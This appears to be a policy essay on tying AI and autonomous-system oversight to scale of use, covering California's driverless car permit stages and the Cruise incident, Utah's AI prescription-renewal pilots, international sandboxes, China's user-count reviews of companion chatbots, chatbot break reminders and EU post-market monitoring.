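A firm that tests its CV tool under Article 60 must stop after six or twelve months, however many applicants the tool has ranked. The start-up with the companion chatbot can offer it to any number of people without seeking approval. The rules don't require officials to examine either product more closely as more people use it.

Some governments instead tie scrutiny to how much a system is used. California requires a company to drive a set distance before it may remove the driver from its cars. In Utah, doctors must check a set number of an AI system's prescription renewals before the system may send any to a pharmacy by itself. Other rules apply after release, such as reviews that begin when a chatbot reaches a certain number of users.

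### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. As California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains, a manufacturer has to take the steps in order:

| Step | Who can take over | Distance required before the next step |
|---|---|---|
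| Testing with a driver | A safety driver in the car | 50,000 miles |
| Driverless testing | Nobody in the car | Another 50,000 miles |
| Commercial deployment | Nobody in the car | No further step |

Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) calculates that a car needs at least 100,000 miles of testing before deployment. Heavy lorries need ten times as many miles at each step.

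The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe. It has to report collisions, system failures, hard braking, cars that get stuck, and the number of miles its cars travel. The mileage makes it possible to calculate collisions per mile, whereas an exit report from an EU sandbox does not have to relate the number of incidents to the amount of use.

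By the rule of three, a fleet that drives 50,000 miles without killing anyone could still have a death rate of 6 per 100,000 miles, about 5,500 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Crashes of all kinds are more common, but still too rare for this distance to reliably reveal a dangerous car. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles by their figures, so a car that crashed ten times as often would have a 39% chance of finishing the 50,000-mile step without a crash.

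The required distance therefore tests for common faults, such as stopping in traffic or braking for shadows. For rarer ones, the DMV relies on the powers it has after issuing each permit. It can limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. It can also revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", although Covington points out that the rules do not define the term.

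### What the steps caught at Cruise, and what they missed

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through an earlier version of these steps. The DMV let it test without drivers in 2020 and deploy its cars in 2021, at first only at night and up to 30 miles an hour. On 10 August 2023, the separate state regulator that controls paid rides allowed Cruise to charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour.

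A week later, a Cruise car and a fire engine collided. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed. Staged permission worked as it should here, because officials could respond to the problem without closing the service.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. This left Cruise with its permit to test with drivers, the first step in the permit process.

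Those 22 days show a weakness in the system, which relies on manufacturers to report their own crashes. The DMV said that it had not initially seen video of the dragging and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video, that a bad internet connection had probably disrupted it, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. California still relies on manufacturers' reports, though it now requires more detail in them.

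The steps also failed to reveal the fault before it injured someone, and longer steps would hardly have helped. When Cruise recalled its cars, it estimated that a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one:

| Distance | If it happens every 10 million miles | If it happens every 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles, the new minimum before deployment | 1% | 0.1% |
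| 5 million miles, roughly Cruise's driverless total by then | 39% | 5% |

A tester could have found the fault in an afternoon by having the car run over a dummy in an empty car park and checking what it did next. A safety case is the natural place to require such a test, but someone has to think of the situation first, and perhaps nobody had considered that a car might drag a person it had just hit.

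### Utah: who checks the prescriptions

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office, together with the industry's regulator, can agree with a company not to enforce a particular state rule against it for a limited time. In October 2025 the office signed such an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions, and the service opened in January 2026.

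A patient proves who they are, photographs the old prescription or the pill bottle, and answers the system's questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The system can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The signed text, which the state published as Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out how the doctors' role shrinks:

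| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Patients must consent, and can ask for a human doctor at any point. Doctronic reports to the state every month, including how often its doctors agreed with the system. In return, the state's licensing division will not take action against it for unlicensed practice as long as it keeps to the agreement, but patients can still sue. According to the Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in these pilots must also have malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves. Article 60 has no such requirement.

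If doctors find no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.24%, or 240 dangerous renewals in every 100,000. That is modest assurance, but far better than none for a task in which mistakes are probably not very rare. If each review takes five minutes, the first phase needs only about 21 hours of a doctor's time.

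A total of 250 prescriptions could also include very few of some types of drug. The drug list covered 191 medicines, from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban. If most early patients wanted blood-pressure pills, doctors might have seen almost no blood thinners before the phase ended. The office has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. If there were ten groups, doctors would check at least 2,500 prescriptions in advance. The office also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide.

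The new rule counts prescriptions rather than patients. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost at once for a second or third prescription. If the system misinterprets a patient's medical history, it may repeat the mistake each time, so 250 prescriptions for 150 people are weaker evidence than 250 prescriptions for 250 people. The office could require totals for both patients and prescriptions.

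### What the first five months showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results that the state published in May. Out of every 1,000 requests, they come to roughly this:

| What the system did | What the first doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
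| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought the system too cautious | 87 |

A second doctor then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and mostly agreed with the system. Of the renewals the system recommended, 97% were approved by at least one doctor. Utah officials wrote in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, that doctors agree with the system about as often as they agree with one another.

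I would treat these figures as no more than encouraging, because the reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new medicine, a doctor reading its notes might see nothing wrong. A second doctor could check this better by phoning some of the patients and asking the questions again. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could include such calls.

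The result also depends on how agreement is counted. For pilots in which AI starts a treatment, Utah requires at least 95% agreement before doctors' checks become lighter. Doctronic's pilot is a different kind, but its system would fall short of 95% if only the first doctor's opinion counted (91%) and pass if agreement with either doctor was enough (97%). Regulators should set the counting method before the first patient signs up.

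A system may also change after doctors have checked it. Doctronic's other founder said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found it too cautious in nearly a third of the cases it referred to them. That may well be right for patients, but the 250 renewals doctors checked would then have come from a more cautious system than the one that works alone. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford University raises a similar worry about "scope creep", in which the maker of an AI system may change it substantially with much less scrutiny once people have accepted it. Restarting the count of checked renewals after a significant change would solve most of this problem.

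Other evidence from the early months is thin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that, after about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit to later phases.

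### The doctors' objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that each renewal is a new clinical decision, since patients can otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce answered that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. That is a good answer for phase 1, but it does not address the board's concern about what comes later. The American College of Physicians (2026) took up that concern in June, when it urged the board to press for physician oversight.

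The board was plainly right about the procedure. The office now consults a working group of its members on new proposals, about 40 of which were waiting when it wrote its slides. Unlike an outright permission, the pilot's phases let the board object while the risk to patients was still small, and let the state keep the service running without having to claim that the system was safe on its own.

The company had expected to move to automatic renewals sooner, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report from July. In August the pilot was still in phase 1. Its twelve-month term ended in October, and the office said that continuing it would be a new decision. The original agreement allowed one extension of up to a year, but the office now says it can grant two.

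In September, Utah went further and let Nolla Health's system issue first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage of 100 patients, in which a doctor approves each prescription, and a second of 500, in which the system prescribes alone and doctors review its decisions afterwards. A hundred patients without a serious mistake would still leave an upper bound of 3% on the rate of such mistakes. That is acceptable for a cream that can irritate the skin, but it would not be for tablets, which the agreement excludes.

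After a severe adverse event or a critical failure, companies in these newer pilots must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having doctors review everything. Others should copy this rule because the return to full review is automatic, so patients get more protection without an official first having to prove that the system caused the harm.

But Utah can waive only its own laws, so both pilots could pass every stage there and still violate federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's product is a medical device that needs approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought such approval.

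### Sandboxes elsewhere

Few other testing schemes take the number of users into account. In 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began helping selected firms test AI on real customers through a scheme called AI Live Testing. In October 2025, the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which could temporarily change rules that hinder a product. Texas opened its sandbox under a law that took effect in January 2026.

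| Scheme | Duration | Consent | Cap on users | Supervisor | Legal relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AI Live Testing | Firms join in cohorts | No special rule | None in general | Financial Conduct Authority | Advice, but financial rules still apply |
| UK, AI Growth Lab (as proposed) | Limited, length not settled | Not settled | Not settled | A central body or the sector's regulator | Temporary changes to specific rules, with core protections excluded |
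| Texas sandbox | Up to 36 months, longer for good cause | No special rule | None in general | Department of Information Resources | No state penalties under the rules it waives, though the AI law's bans remain |
| EU standalone test | Six months, plus six on notice | Yes, except in some police tests | None | Market surveillance authority | The test does not count as release |
| EU sandbox | Until the date in the sandbox plan | Probably, for tests on real people | None | The sandbox authority | No fines under the AI Act for firms that follow guidance in good faith |

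Any of these supervisors could presumably ask for a limit on users as a condition of a particular test. But where the general rules set no limit, a firm that wants a hundred thousand subjects has the advantage, because an official who wants to begin with a hundred has to justify the lower number. Texas seems to me the most exposed to this problem, since a test there can run for three years without a cap, which is long enough for it to become the firm's regular business.

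### China: a review at a million users

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and engage people emotionally. The rules are aimed at products like companion chatbots, which hardly any EU rule on testing covers.

Under the draft, a provider had to carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial authority when it launched such a service, when it made major technical changes, and when the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment had to cover the number of users, their ages, how long they used the service, and how the provider recognised users at high risk.

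The second threshold is more useful, because many people register and never return. Either could still come too late for a product that grows quickly. A provider whose service grew as fast as Meta's Muse would still be assessing its service at one million users while serving several million. A review would have more effect if the provider had to begin it at half the threshold, or pause growth until someone had read the report.

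The draft also required a pop-up to remind individual users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

### Reminders in companion chatbots

American states require similar reminders, but not reviews based on the number of users. Under New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, a provider must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not talking to a human, though it need not do so more than once a day. It must repeat the reminder at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires providers to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Both laws also require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A 2025 Utah law requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

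There seems to be no published trial of whether these legally required reminders work in companion chatbots, so the nearest evidence comes from gambling. Michael Auer and colleagues compared two sets of about 400,000 sessions at an online casino, one from before it introduced a pop-up message and one from after. The message told players when they had played 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. Before the change, 5 of the roughly 4,200 players who reached that point stopped at once, compared with 45 of roughly 4,200 afterwards.

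The pop-up made people about nine times as likely to stop, but about 99% of them still carried on. In a later study, a message that also told players how few others gambled for so long roughly doubled the share who stopped, to 1.4%. The wording of a message matters, but on-screen messages do little to interrupt a habit.

Reminding people that a chatbot is not human may be weaker still. Kirk and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to AI, and their attachment grew anyway. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use AI companions, argued in 2026 that such reminders could even do harm, since a lonely person may find it painful to hear again that their confidant isn't real. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is a machine and will not judge them. The argument draws on related research, and nobody has shown that reminders hurt many users, but it is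 a reason to test reminders before more states copy the rule.

The three-hour reminder is also poorly timed. A student who uses an AI companion for one long afternoon gets it, but a woman who talks to hers for 50 minutes every evening, or about 300 hours a year, never does. If lawmakers are worried about dependence, a trigger based on hours per month would reach the right people more often.

The reminders may still be useful, since they cost almost nothing and may help a child who is unsure what the chatbot is. A provider could show different versions to different users and find out within weeks whether the reminders shorten sessions. Learning whether they affect loneliness would take months. A legislature could require providers to run that comparison and publish the results, which would be worth more than shortening the interval between reminders from three hours to two.

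### Monitoring after release in the EU

The AI Act limits how long a real-world test can last, but once a high-risk system is on the market, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use this data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems. For the CV tool, monitoring could mean comparing interview rates by age across all the provider's customers, which no single employer can do.

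The provider must write a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. The Commission was originally going to set a binding template for the plan, but is now due to issue guidance instead by September 2027, three months before the duties on Annex III systems begin. A firm that waits for the guidance will have little time to build the software that gathers the data and to persuade customers to share it.

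The article requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but it sets no number of users above which monitoring must be more thorough. On paper, a firm with 200 users has the same duty as a firm with 20 million. A risk to 20 million people is arguably larger, and an authority should read the article that way. The guidance could make this reading much easier to enforce by setting thresholds, such as requiring an outside analysis once a CV tool has ranked a million people.

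Many products fall outside the article altogether:

- Companion chatbots and personal agents, unless their intended purpose makes them high-risk.
- Systems in an Annex III area whose provider has concluded that they pose no significant risk.
- High-risk systems released before the duties start, until their design changes significantly.
- Cars, aircraft and machinery, for which monitoring depends on the sectoral laws.
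- Systems still under test, since the duty follows release.
- General-purpose models as such, which have their own chapter of duties.

Some duties in EU law already depend on the number of users. When the Commission decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, it may consider how many people and businesses use it, and the AI Act presumes a high impact on the market if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their effects on matters including mental well-being and pay for independent audits. A companion chatbot with three million lonely users would fall below that threshold and also outside Article 72 of the AI Act.

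### Do staged permits slow good products and protect large firms?

Each step takes time, and people who would have benefited have to wait. Doctronic's founders point out that many patients stop taking their medicine because renewing a prescription is too much trouble, and nearly all of Utah's counties lack doctors in at least some places. If the system is as good as the early figures suggest, a long first phase also harms patients, though they can't be identified. The delay is clearer in California. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the state did not allow tests of autonomous vehicles above 10,000 pounds until April 2026, while the technology advanced in Texas.

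That ban, however, was the opposite of a staged permit, which lets a company start small instead of waiting for full approval. The first stage can start quickly. Doctronic's patients have been getting renewals since January, with a doctor checking each one. Much of the delay since then seems to come from deciding when to move to the next stage, and neither the company nor its patients had a date for that decision. A regulator could promise to decide within, say, 30 days of receiving the figures. If it doesn't respond in time, the company should stay at its present stage, unlike under Article 60, where silence counts as approval.

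The complaint that the rules favour large firms is stronger, but it depends on what the rule counts. California sets a minimum number of test miles. A company with 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour covers 50,000 miles in 20 hours, while one with five cars that each drive 100 miles a day needs 100 days and must pay its safety drivers throughout. A heavy-lorry start-up must cover 500,000 miles at each step. Such minimums favour companies with the largest fleets, and regulators could soften them by accepting miles from other states or evidence from a test track.

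A cap on the number of users would restrict large companies more than start-ups. Most start-ups would be glad to have 100,000 users in their first six months, so a cap at that level would not affect them, but it would affect a company that can offer a new agent to a billion existing customers at once. Paperwork is still a heavier burden on small firms, which is a reason to require very little of it in the first stage. A short plan, a named contact and a user count might be enough for the first thousand users.

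Caps also help with the failures that a short test cannot reveal. Imagine a permit for the companion chatbot that allows 1,000 users at first and ten times as many every three months, provided that the start-up keeps following the first group. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the product harms one person in 20 after nine months of use, and that everyone keeps using it:

| Month | Users allowed | Longest use so far | People harmed so far |
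|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | None | 0 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 3 months | 0 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 6 months | 0 |
| 9 | 1,000,000 | 9 months | About 50 |

The next 9,000 people don't reach nine months of use until month 12, so the start-up has three months to notice the 50 cases and act. If ten million people had joined in the first six weeks, as with Muse, about 500,000 of them would be harmed at almost the same time, and the first warning would come too late for nearly all of them.

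The scheme needs somebody to keep checking on the first thousand users, and a comparison group if the harm also happens without chatbots. Early users may be hardier than later ones. The Cruise fault would have passed through every stage undetected, because it was rare rather than slow to appear. A good product would take nine months to reach its millionth user, which is a real loss if the product is, for example, an effective therapy for people who cannot get any other.

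For that reason, the initial number of users and the pace of growth should depend on how severe and how reversible the likely harm is. Utah's office follows roughly this principle when it demands more evidence for riskier treatments. An app that suggests recipes needs no stages. An AI companion for lonely teenagers could reasonably start with a few hundred users, and the start-up could sign them up, with their parents' consent, in a week.
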